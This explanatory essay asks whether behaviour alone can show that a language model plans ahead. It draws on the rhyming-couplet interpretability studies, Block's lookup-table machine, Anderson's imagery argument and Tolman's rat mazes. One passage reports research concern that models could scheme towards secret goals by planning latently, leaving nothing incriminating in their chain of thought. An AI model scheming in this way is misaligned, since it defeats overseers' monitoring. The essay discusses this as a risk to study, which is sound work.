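# Can behaviour show whether a language model plans or only reacts?

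## What separates planning from reacting in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next piece across a very large body of text. This has encouraged the view that it can only react to the text so far, without being guided by a word it will write later. Several research groups have tested this view, many of them starting from the same rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

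The second line rhymes with the first and makes sense after it. A person might think of "rabbit" first and then write a line that ends with it, or start writing and look for a rhyme for "grab it" only near the end. Both methods could produce the same line, so it is hard to tell from the line alone what happened inside the model.

### How the model produces a line

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters such as a line break. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling means picking one token according to those probabilities. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Lindsey and colleagues always took the most likely token, so chance played no part in "rabbit". The model's computation on the prompt and the words it had already written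 determined that choice.

That computation passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation or hidden state. Attention components carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while other components work on each position separately. When the model is about to produce the last word of the second line, attention can still reach what the model computed at "grab it" in the first line, so the model can rhyme without carrying a plan through the second line.

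A plan can also appear in the text, where anyone can read it. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call planning explicit when the model outputs its plan and implicit when the plan exists only in hidden activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, call implicit planning latent planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote no steps between the first and second lines of the couplet, so any plan it had was latent.

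### Five ways to arrive at "rabbit"

The simplest explanation is a learned habit. Carrots and rabbits often appear together in writing, so training could have given the model a direct link from cues like "carrot" to the word "rabbit". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes reflexes as automatic stimulus-response patterns of this sort, and discusses a related view that language models are little more than look-up tables that return memorised continuations with some randomness. If that is right, the model produces each word of the second line from the words before it, without representing any word still to come.

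Improvisation requires somewhat more. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use this couplet to define it: the model generates one token after another and selects a rhyming word only at the final position. It would write "His hunger was like a starving" only because that sensibly continues a story about a carrot. Near the end of the line, attention would retrieve the sound of "grab it", and sound and topic together would make "rabbit" the most probable next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the researchers' paper, reports that they had expected to find something like this. Other models may work this way. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a mechanism in the Qwen-3 family that retrieves the rhyme from earlier text when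 the line is about to end.

A third possibility is forward planning alone. By the line break, the model has formed a state that represents "rabbit", and that state later causes "rabbit" to appear but doesn't affect the words in between. "Like a starving" then leaves room for an animal only by luck. A model of this kind should sometimes write a line that the planned word doesn't fit. If the line had begun "His hunger was a powerful", for example, "rabbit" would have made little sense as the next word.

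In backward planning, the model uses its representation of the goal word, the later word it is aiming for, to choose the words that lead up to it, so they don't fit the goal word by luck. The line contains "like a starving" because the model is aiming for "rabbit". If the goal word were "habit", the earlier words should be different. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's representation of "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

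The most demanding hypothesis is that the model compares several candidate goal words and writes towards the best one. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that responds to one recognisable concept, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. This doesn't establish that the model compares the two words, because the features may only reflect a spread of probability over them, with the stronger one prevailing. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for studying what a model represents before it commits to an output, treats deliberation as more than representing a possible future. Deliberation may involve examining candidate outcomes, evaluating them and selecting one by comparing them. For the couplet, this would mean something like working out what sort of line each word allows and settling on "rabbit" because its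 line is better.

Each of these hypotheses claims more than the one before, but a later one doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A model might compare "rabbit" with "habit", pick one, and still write the middle of the line without taking that choice into account. A model also doesn't have to work the same way every time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that their tools may have missed some of the features, or that the model may not always plan.

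### Representation and planning are separate questions

Improvisation, like planning, can involve representation, so the five hypotheses do not divide simply into representing and reacting. An improvising model can have an internal state that comes between the first line and the last word, carries a specific content (the sound of "grab it") and affects what the model writes. Such a state is an intervening representation. But the improvising model has no representation of "rabbit" before that word is due.

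Yetman's account of representation helps to show why this is more than a verbal point. In machine learning, Yetman complains, people use the word for almost any state between input and output, and it then explains very little. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R to represent some feature z:

- R carries information about z. In the technical sense, the mutual information I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) is greater than zero, where H(R) is the entropy of R (the average surprise at its value) and H(R | z) is the entropy that remains once z is known.
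- The system can exploit this information, so that its behaviour towards z can depend on R in a way that suits R's content.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surrounding conditions.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Now let z be the sound that ends the first line. Suppose that a state at the end of that line lets the model rhyme whether the line is about carrots or moonlight, and that changing the state spoils the rhyme. That state plausibly meets all four conditions, even though the model never chose "rabbit" in advance.

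Yetman also limits the account to representations that are meant to fit the world, as a map is meant to fit a city. This leaves out representations that the world is meant to be changed to fit, such as intentions. The remembered rhyme sound is like a map because it records something about text that already exists, whereas a planned "rabbit" is like an intention because the model writes text to match it. A model could therefore have many representations that meet Yetman's conditions, and whether it plans would still be an open question.

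In stimulus-response processing, a model produces each output from cues in the present input, and no representation of a later output guides it. Improvisation is still reacting by this definition, however complex the states involved.

| Hypothesis | Intervening representation | "Rabbit" represented before the second line begins | Middle words depend on "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | None needed | No | No |
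| Improvisation | Yes, of the rhyme sound | No | No |
| Forward planning only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forward and backward planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of candidates | Yes, of several words | Yes, with rivals | Yes, on the winning word |

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen define the upper end of this range, which they call latent planning. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a planned token or concept t that meets two conditions. The first condition, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output t at a later position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes first. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words after which t fits.

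Maar and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. They define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of goal words at later positions, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful only if the early representations causally influence whether the goal word appears and the intermediate tokens make the goal word more likely.

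The second condition rules out cases where a model only retrieves a fact slightly before using it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the token "Texas", a model may already have a representation of "Austin", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing later. This is forward planning by the definition above. But the only word in between is "is", which English grammar makes likely no matter which city is the capital, so the representation of "Austin" did not help prepare for the word. If this were enough for planning, nearly any early retrieval would qualify. In another of their examples, "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun, so an early representation of "accountant" can influence the article before the noun appears.

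Nainani and colleagues include a similar requirement in their test. A feature counts as a planning feature only if it promotes some later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the goal, and removes the goal token from the output. They label a case "can't say" when the goal token already occurs in the prompt or when suppression reduces the output to nonsense. Their test is easier to automate than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, but less strict. It requires the words in between to change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen require them to suit the goal, and disturbing a model's internals can change words without making them suit any particular goal.

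The weakest form of forward planning is still hard to distinguish from improvisation. Maar and colleagues speak of encoding "properties" of the goal word, and the sound of a rhyme is such a property. A state at the end of the first line that encodes the sound of "grab it" therefore carries information about both the word to come and the words just read. Planning and improvisation both predict this state, and both predict that altering it will alter the rhyme, since an improvising model uses it later. Better evidence for a plan would be a state that favours "rabbit" over "habit", or intermediate words that vary with the goal word.

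### Looser and stricter uses of the word

Some researchers use "planning" in a less specific sense. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on models' activations at the end of a prompt. The probes predicted attributes of responses the models had not yet begun to write, including the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would feature and the answer to a multiple-choice question. By the paper's definition, a model exhibits "response planning" if such a probe makes non-trivial predictions.

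Hanna and Ameisen reject this usage. They give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet counting in twos requires no plan. More generally, a probe can read information from a model that the model never uses. The disagreement is partly over the word "planning". Dong and colleagues may be right about what information is present early on, but their results would still leave open whether that information guides the response. In the couplet, reading "rabbit" from the line break with a probe does not yet show whether the model is planning ahead or the first line is merely correlated with the couplet's likely ending.

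Ma and Rui distinguish planning-compatible representations from causally active planning sites. A position in the text holds a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there substantially better than elsewhere. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its activation with one from a run on a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that other rhyme. The second definition is much stricter, but neither covers the words between that position and the rhyme, so a model could have a causally active site at the line break and still do no backward planning.

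In the study of problem solving, planning usually has a stricter meaning, which is working out which actions will reach a goal and in what order. Maar and colleagues respond to an argument of this kind from Kambhampati and colleagues, who hold that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. They reply that people's general capacity for planning is also limited, yet people still plan ahead when they speak. Shaping a line of verse towards a rhyme may need no more than this limited ability. Maar and colleagues do not claim that their models plan in the stricter sense.

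### Why it matters for judging models by their outputs

Much testing of language models relies on behavioural evidence, which comes only from a model's inputs and outputs, including its output probabilities and what it says about itself. Ma and Rui point out that standard behavioural tests may systematically underestimate models' ability to plan if the planning is hidden from outside observers. Hanna and Ameisen connect this to scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. Researchers have caught models scheming by reading their chains of thought, but a model with strong latent planning might write nothing incriminating there. This is a future risk for the Qwen-3 models they examined, which showed little complex planning, though the simpler forms grew with model size.

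Outputs can also mislead by suggesting a plan where there was none. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and it answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." That line rhymes and fits the first about as well as the rabbit line does, but they found no evidence in their test that the model had planned it.

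## Can two different mechanisms produce identical outputs?

An argument much older than language models suggests that no amount of testing outputs is guaranteed to show whether a model plans or improvises, because two systems can differ inside and still respond identically to every input. More prompts, or a closer look at the output probabilities, might still have answered the question for Gemma-2-2B's line about a crunchy habit.

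### Machines that no experiment can separate

The mathematician Edward Moore set out the problem in a 1956 paper of thought experiments on simple machines. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol moves it from one state to another, and each state produces an output symbol. An experimenter can enter any sequence of symbols and read the outputs but can't open the machine. Two states are indistinguishable if every input sequence gives the same outputs from both.

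Suppose a machine has to show whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. Two states are enough. Another machine could do the same job with four states, counting from 0 to 3 and then starting again at 0, and showing "even" at 0 and 2 and "odd" at 1 and 3. Unlike the two-state machine, it distinguishes a count of 1 from a count of 3, but no experiment that observes only outputs can reveal this, because the outputs never depend on it.

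*Inexhaustible uncertainty*, an exposition of Moore's work, restates a theorem that in some machines, every pair of states gives different outputs on some experiment, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. An input that separates two states can send two others to the same next state, and no later input can then reveal which of those two the machine started in. This matters less for language models because a researcher can restart a model from the same prompt and try a different experiment. Restarting doesn't help distinguish the counting machines, because they give the same outputs on every experiment.

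In *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, Phillips quotes Moore's opening remarks, which restrict Moore's paper to deterministic machines. A language model's internal calculations are deterministic, but its token sampling usually isn't. "The same output" from two models therefore has to mean that both give every possible text the same probability.

### A conversation partner made of stored replies

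Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, extended the idea from simple machines to conversation. Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. He developed this view from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

Block imagines a machine that works from a list. Its programmers write down every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, and keep the strings in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types the next sentence in that string, B. The interrogator answers with C, and the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though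 it can keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, whatever the interrogator says.

A conversation on the list might contain a remark in its second sentence that sets up a joke in its sixth. The programmer who wrote the conversation planned this, but a reader of the transcript would naturally conclude that the speaker did. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so plays brilliantly without working out any moves himself. Language models learn from text whose writers often planned what they wrote, so signs of planning in a model's output could come from those writers' planning rather than the model's own.

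*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, something the machine types would reveal the lack, and Block's case against the behavioural view of intelligence would fail. Two different mechanisms could still produce identical outputs, because searching a list and composing a reply are different processes whether or not either is intelligent, and a complete enough list can contain any reply that a system composing its own would give.

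Another objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation needs about 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view under attack is a claim about what intelligence means. This reply serves Block's purpose but is of little use to someone studying an actual language model, whose mechanism must fit in a computer. Block also considers requiring the machine to avoid an exponential search, but points out that this requirement concerns internal processing, so anyone who adds it is no longer defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

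### Changing the process to fit the representation

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed over whether people imagine things in a picture-like format or in abstract descriptions called propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data could not settle this. A theory of representation predicts no behaviour until it includes the processes that operate on the representation, so an experiment tests the two together. A rival theory with a different representation can predict the same behaviour if its processes are changed to compensate.

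Anderson's proof divides what happens between a stimulus and a response into three operations. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, changes that representation into another, and decoding, D, turns the result into a response. The response to S is therefore D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival theory with different representations, and suppose that a one-to-one function f converts each original representation into one of the rival's, with a computable inverse f⁻¹ that converts it back. The rival encodes S as f(E(S)). Its transformation T\* converts back to the original format, applies T and converts forward again, and its decoding D\* converts back and applies D:

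T\* = f T f⁻¹ and D\* = D f⁻¹

The conversions cancel, so the rival gives the same response to every stimulus:

D\*(T\*(f(E(S)))) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D(T(E(S)))

Anderson illustrates this with an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. One theory holds that the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. Anderson's alternative stores the letter as a list of propositions about its line segments and angles, and changes the angle of orientation in equally small steps. Under both theories, a letter with a greater tilt needs more steps. Anderson points out that gradual change is no less arbitrary for a grid than for a list, since a computer can turn a grid through a large angle as easily as through a small one.

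Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued for propositions, disputed Anderson's conclusion in 1979. He held that a good computational theory has to match the steps people take to reach a response as well as the response itself. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, his 1978 and 1981 surveys gave the leading role to "relative complexity evidence". The idea is that if a theory requires more steps for one problem than for another, people should take longer to solve that problem or find it harder.

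Anderson answered that the rival theory goes through a step for each of the original's steps, so it can also match reaction times if its steps take exactly as long. This may mean assuming that the conversions are very fast, and Anderson conceded that better knowledge of physiology could rule this out. Pylyshyn's reply therefore works only if evidence other than behaviour establishes how long each step takes. Timing is even less informative for language models. A standard transformer, the design behind these models, runs every token through the same stack of layers, so a word that needed a plan goes through no more layers than a word that didn't.

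Hayes-Roth, in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978, published in a journal in 1979), found five fallacies in Anderson's argument. One was the belief that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. Anderson does state this as a condition, which means the rival must preserve every distinction the original makes. This is hard to satisfy when the dispute is about planning. A writer that plans might pick "rabbit" or "habit" at random before starting a line. Its state then depends on which word it picked, while an improvising writer has picked nothing and is in the same state either way, so no one-to-one function can relate their states.

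If the planner is deterministic, its goal word depends only on the text so far, and the condition can hold. But the rival that the proof guarantees converts its own state back into the planner's before every step, including the goal word. Since it reconstructs the plan each time, it is not really improvising. Anderson expects simpler rivals to exist in practice, and finds one for the rotated letters, but the proof doesn't guarantee them. Hayes-Roth also holds that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively. Anderson could accept that for any fixed set of processes, since each pair of representation and process leads to predictions that can be wrong.

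Anderson's theorem therefore gives only limited support to the claim that planning and improvisation can look identical. Probability theory supports it more directly.

### A noun and its article

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, write x for the visible prefix and h for a hidden state. With the model's parameters fixed, h is a function of x, which includes any tokens already sampled. Someone who already knows x and can calculate with it therefore learns nothing further about a future text Y from h:

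P(Y | x, h) = P(Y | x)

A plan in the hidden state adds no information that the prefix lacks, but it can still be useful, just as the answer to 17 × 23 is useful to someone who has only the question. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimate the mutual information between hidden states at the prefix and those at later tokens. Across a collection of prefixes, this can be well above zero because different prefixes lead to different futures, even though the hidden state is redundant once the prefix is known. They use the measure for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

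If a plan depends only on the prefix, a system without the plan may be able to produce the same words from that prefix. For example, the opening "Someone who handles financial records is" could continue with an article and then "accountant" (probability 0.6), "auditor" (0.1) or "bookkeeper" (0.3). These numbers are invented.

A noun-first system draws one of the three nouns and then writes the article that fits it. An article-first system chooses the article before any noun, using stored probabilities of 0.7 for "an" and 0.3 for "a". After "an", it looks up the nouns that can follow and picks "accountant" with probability 6/7 or "auditor" with probability 1/7. After "a", it always writes "bookkeeper".

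| Phrase | Noun-first system | Article-first system |
|---|---|---|
| "an accountant" | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
| "an auditor" | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1 |
| "a bookkeeper" | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

Both systems produce "an accountant" six times in ten, and no number of samples would distinguish them. Only the noun-first system selects a noun before it writes the article.

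A transformer can't secretly pick a noun at random before it outputs the article, because it has no randomness before the sampling step. It could instead represent all three nouns with their probabilities, add 0.6 and 0.1 to get 0.7 for "an", and leave the choice between "accountant" and "auditor" until after it outputs the article. Its representation of "accountant" would then influence the article before the model had settled on that noun. Its output probabilities would again match those stored in the article-first system. Experiments are needed to find out how real models choose between "a" and "an".

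The example is an instance of a general rule. Let c be the prompt and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the words that follow it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole text is a product of word-by-word probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Now suppose that a planner wrote the text, and let z stand for its plan. Each factor is an average over the plans that are still possible given the words so far:

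P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ_z P(z | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | c, z, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

For the word "an" in the example, z is the noun and the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The plan appears only on the right-hand side. The left-hand side is a single number for each context and next word, so these numbers could go into a table. A system that reads the table and samples from it has no plan, but it will write every text with exactly the same probability as the planner.

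The chain rule also lets a planner match the output of any system that writes word by word. The planner draws a complete text in advance, with the probability that the rule assigns to it, and then copies it out. Block's paper describes a similar pair of machines. The list-searching machine picks a whole conversation and types only its next sentence, while the other arranges the replies as a tree and has to find only the next branch. If the branches were chosen with the right probabilities, the two machines would produce the same transcripts with the same frequencies.

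The table can still match the planner when a tester types in words that the planner would never have written. A transformer's next-token probabilities depend on the preceding text, regardless of who wrote it, so the table can include rows for the tester's words as well.

### What a finite model cannot store

Such a table would be far too large to build. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different contexts of 100 tokens, and each context needs its own row of probabilities. A model with a trillion parameters has only 10^12 numbers. Any real model must therefore compress, using the same parameters for an enormous number of contexts.

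Compression rules out a literal lookup table, but a model can compress by reacting to a few cues and ignoring the rest. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looked for key words and ranked them. In "My father is afraid of everybody", "father" outranked "everybody", so the program answered with one of its stock questions about fathers. It could accept any sentence because it used so little of most of them. A rule that raises the probability of "an" whenever the text mentions financial records would be just as compact, and so would a rule that finds a rhyme by storing the last sound in a line.

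Limited space may still favour planning. A model needs the probabilities of the possible nouns anyway to write the noun well. If it works them out one token early, it can choose the article by adding up the probabilities of the nouns that begin with a vowel sound, without learning a separate rule about articles for each kind of context. However, most English nouns begin with a consonant sound, so a model that nearly always prefers "a" will usually be right and needs almost no space to do it. The advantage of planning during training would depend on how often this simpler method fails.

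Anderson tried to use parsimony and efficiency to choose between theories of imagery, but they favoured different theories. Parsimony favoured a single abstract code for everything, since one set of laws could then cover both words and pictures. Three codes looked better on grounds of efficiency, because programming languages had acquired separate formats for lists, arrays and strings for good practical reasons. Parsimony and efficiency are reasons to expect one mechanism rather than another, but they are weak evidence about what any particular model does.

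The need to compress matters more for testing. A system is fully equivalent to the planner only if it reproduces every one of the planner's probabilities. A small set of cue-driven rules will get many of them right and some wrong, most likely where a cue and the coming noun call for different articles. Behavioural tests can search for those cases and rule out particular rules. They can't rule out every set of rules, because someone can always propose a more elaborate set that covers the latest results. But the more cases the rules have to cover, the less plausible it is that a model has room for them.

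### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

A mathematical result also seems to favour inferring internals from behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and researchers apply it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, where P_ss′(a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.

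The theorem depends on assumptions about both the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can observe the state fully.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. A simple goal is to reach some state, or perform some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences of up to n sub-goals, where n is the depth, or offer the agent alternatives.
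- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. The number δ is its failure rate.

Given these assumptions, the policy fully determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent always performs as well as possible (δ = 0), the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model in its policy if its goals are long enough.

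Recovery works by offering the agent either-or goals and seeing which alternative it pursues. As a simplified example, suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability, and the agent chooses between bets on how many of 50 presses will open it. It prefers "more than 34" to "34 or fewer", but it prefers "35 or fewer" to "more than 35". A good agent would choose this way if the door opens about 70% of the time, so its choices reveal the probability without anyone looking inside the agent.

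Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the assumption about failure rates. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, behave randomly, or are less general.

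The result does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. An agent that only has to bring about the right state with its next action needs to know which action is best, not how likely each one is to work. Given two buttons, it will press the same one whether they work 90% and 20% of the time or 60% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bound on any transition probability, so a perfect score on one-step tasks is no evidence of a world model.

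A language model writing a couplet doesn't fit the theorem's setting well. If the text is the environment and the tokens are the actions, the transitions are trivial, since writing "an" adds "an" to the text with certainty. The theorem also requires that the agent can return to earlier states, which a writer that can only add words can't do. The theorem is more informative about agents that pursue long goals in environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. Even for those agents, it concerns what the policy implies about the environment, not which outcome the agent had in mind when it acted.

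An observer may be able to recover a world model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't represent one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof applies to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture, so it would apply to a vast lookup table that paired every history and goal with a good action. An observer could extract accurate transition probabilities from the table's choices even if none of its entries recorded a probability. According to Markman and Dietrich (2000), the classical view in cognitive science assumes, among other things, that representations are mediating states that carry information. Yetman's conditions are stricter, and include a causal role in producing the behaviour. The observer works out the transition probabilities afterwards, and they play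 no part in how the table selects an action.

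## How have psychologists inferred plans from behaviour?

Psychologists who studied learning in the first half of the twentieth century couldn't see whether a rat running through a maze expected to find food at the end. They had to judge from its turns and mistakes whether it was heading for a goal or responding to one corner after another.

### Rats in mazes

Stimulus-response theorists held that learning strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, their favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. On this view, a rat turns left at a junction because turning left there has been rewarded before, and it needs no idea of what lies ahead. Clark Hull, at Yale, tried to make the theory exact. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*,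 he aimed to predict the probability of each response on each trial, using quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive that he tied to observable events.

Edward Tolman thought that rats learn how a place is laid out and use this "cognitive map" to get what they want. A former student, quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning*, remembered Tolman saying in a lecture that stimulus-response (S-R) theory needed at least an O, for "organism", between the S and the R.

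Tolman's best-known evidence comes from an experiment with Charles Honzik in 1930. Hungry rats ran a maze with many blind alleys, and the experimenters counted their wrong turns each day. One group found food at the end from day 1, and another group never did. A third group found nothing for ten days and then found food from day 11 onwards. (Tolman and Honzik assembled this comparison from two studies, so the groups did not all come from one experiment.)

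A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows that errors fell steadily among rats that always found food in a maze and stayed high among rats that never did. A third group first found food at the end of the maze on day 11, and their errors dropped sharply on day 12, the first run on which knowing about the food could help them. One meal seems too little to build up the right habit at every junction. Tolman concluded that the rats had already learned the maze but had lacked a reason to show it, and he called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) similarly claims that reward affects performance rather than learning.

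The result is good evidence that the rats had learned something before day 11, but weaker evidence that they had a map. Ormrod notes that the unfed rats also improved somewhat, and that the third group later did better than the rats fed from the start. A stimulus-response theorist could argue that being lifted out of the maze was a small reward, enough to form habits that the rats had little incentive to use. Hull's later theory allowed incentive to change quickly while habit strength stayed the same.

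A shortcut is harder to explain in this way, because the animal has no habit of taking it. In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained rats to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow several turns to some food. They then blocked the alley and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. The most popular path, which about a third of the rats took, led close to where the food had been. However, a lamp was near the food, so the rats may have had a map or may simply have learned to approach the light.

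### Hull's covert responses

Hull had his own explanation of how a goal could affect behaviour before the animal reached it. A rat that eats at the end of a maze chews and salivates, and the sights and smells there come to trigger those responses. Other parts of the maze look and smell similar, and the rat is hungry throughout, so a fraction of the eating response begins to occur earlier in the run. Hull called this a fractional anticipatory goal response (r_g). This partial response produces sensations (s_g), which can cue running or turning.

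At the first junction, then, the rat already has an internal cue that depends on the food at the end. A single meal might change its behaviour throughout the maze if the places along the way were similar enough to the place where it ate.

This reply makes the dispute less clear-cut. Hull's r_g occurs early, reflects a particular goal and helps cause the behaviour that reaches it, which is close to what researchers on language models call forward planning. The two sides still disagree about how the state arises and what the animal does with it. For Hull it was a conditioned response that acted as one more cue, whereas a rat with a map could use the map to find a route it had never taken.

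### Summaries of behaviour and claims about its causes

The psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl (1948) saw that theorists were using the same vocabulary for two kinds of concept, and proposed calling one kind intervening variables and the other hypothetical constructs. An intervening variable summarises a relation between observable quantities. Electrical resistance is an example, because stating a wire's resistance means saying how much current will flow at a given voltage. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, refers to something that exists or happens unobserved.

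Hull's habit strength was an intervening variable, at least in its mathematical form:

habit strength = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t is its delay, t′ is the time between the stimulus and the response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. An experimenter can measure every variable on the right, and "habit strength" is a name for their combined effect. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that grouping the terms differently would give 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables. It would make no sense to accept the measurements and deny that habit strength exists, because the term refers only to those measurements.

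Hull's r_g is a hypothetical construct, because it is supposed to be a real event in the rat's muscles and nerves. The hypothesis must predict behaviour in every maze correctly, but it could do so and still be false, because some other internal process might lead to the same predictions. MacCorquodale and Meehl also think that such a construct should be compatible with what is known at the next level down, in this case physiology. Their example is Freud's libido, which supposedly flows and gets dammed up, although the nervous system has no structure that could carry such a flow.

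MacCorquodale and Meehl found Tolman's system almost free of hidden entities, though one might expect him to use more of them than Hull. They thought he departed from his own definition of an intervening variable when he borrowed one of Hull's diagrams. Delmore's *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (2025) makes the related argument that reading Tolman's 1948 essay on maps as an early work of cognitive psychology badly distorts its meaning.

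Someone who says that a language model plans its rhymes may mean only that the earlier words in its lines tend to lead up to the last one, which could be established by examining enough lines. They may instead mean that the plan is an activation at the line break, but the model could produce all the same lines without that activation.

### Making the goal worthless

Later psychologists looked for designs in which a habit and a goal-directed action would lead to different behaviour. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment based on outcome devaluation, which means making a reward unattractive after an animal has learned to work for it. The experiment had three stages:

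1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received another kind of pellet that did not depend on pressing.
2. With the lever absent, the experimenters followed one kind of pellet with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one.
3. The lever returned, but pressing it no longer produced any pellets.

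In the third stage, the rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free pellets. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. If reward merely strengthened a connection between the lever and pressing, the illness should have made no difference, because the rats had never pressed the lever and then felt ill, and no pellets arrived during the test for them to learn from. The rats seem to have connected pressing with a particular food and taken its new value into account.

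Adams reported in 1982 that rats' sensitivity to the food's value could disappear with practice. After the food was devalued, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Before that, an observer could easily have thought both groups were pressing for the same reason.

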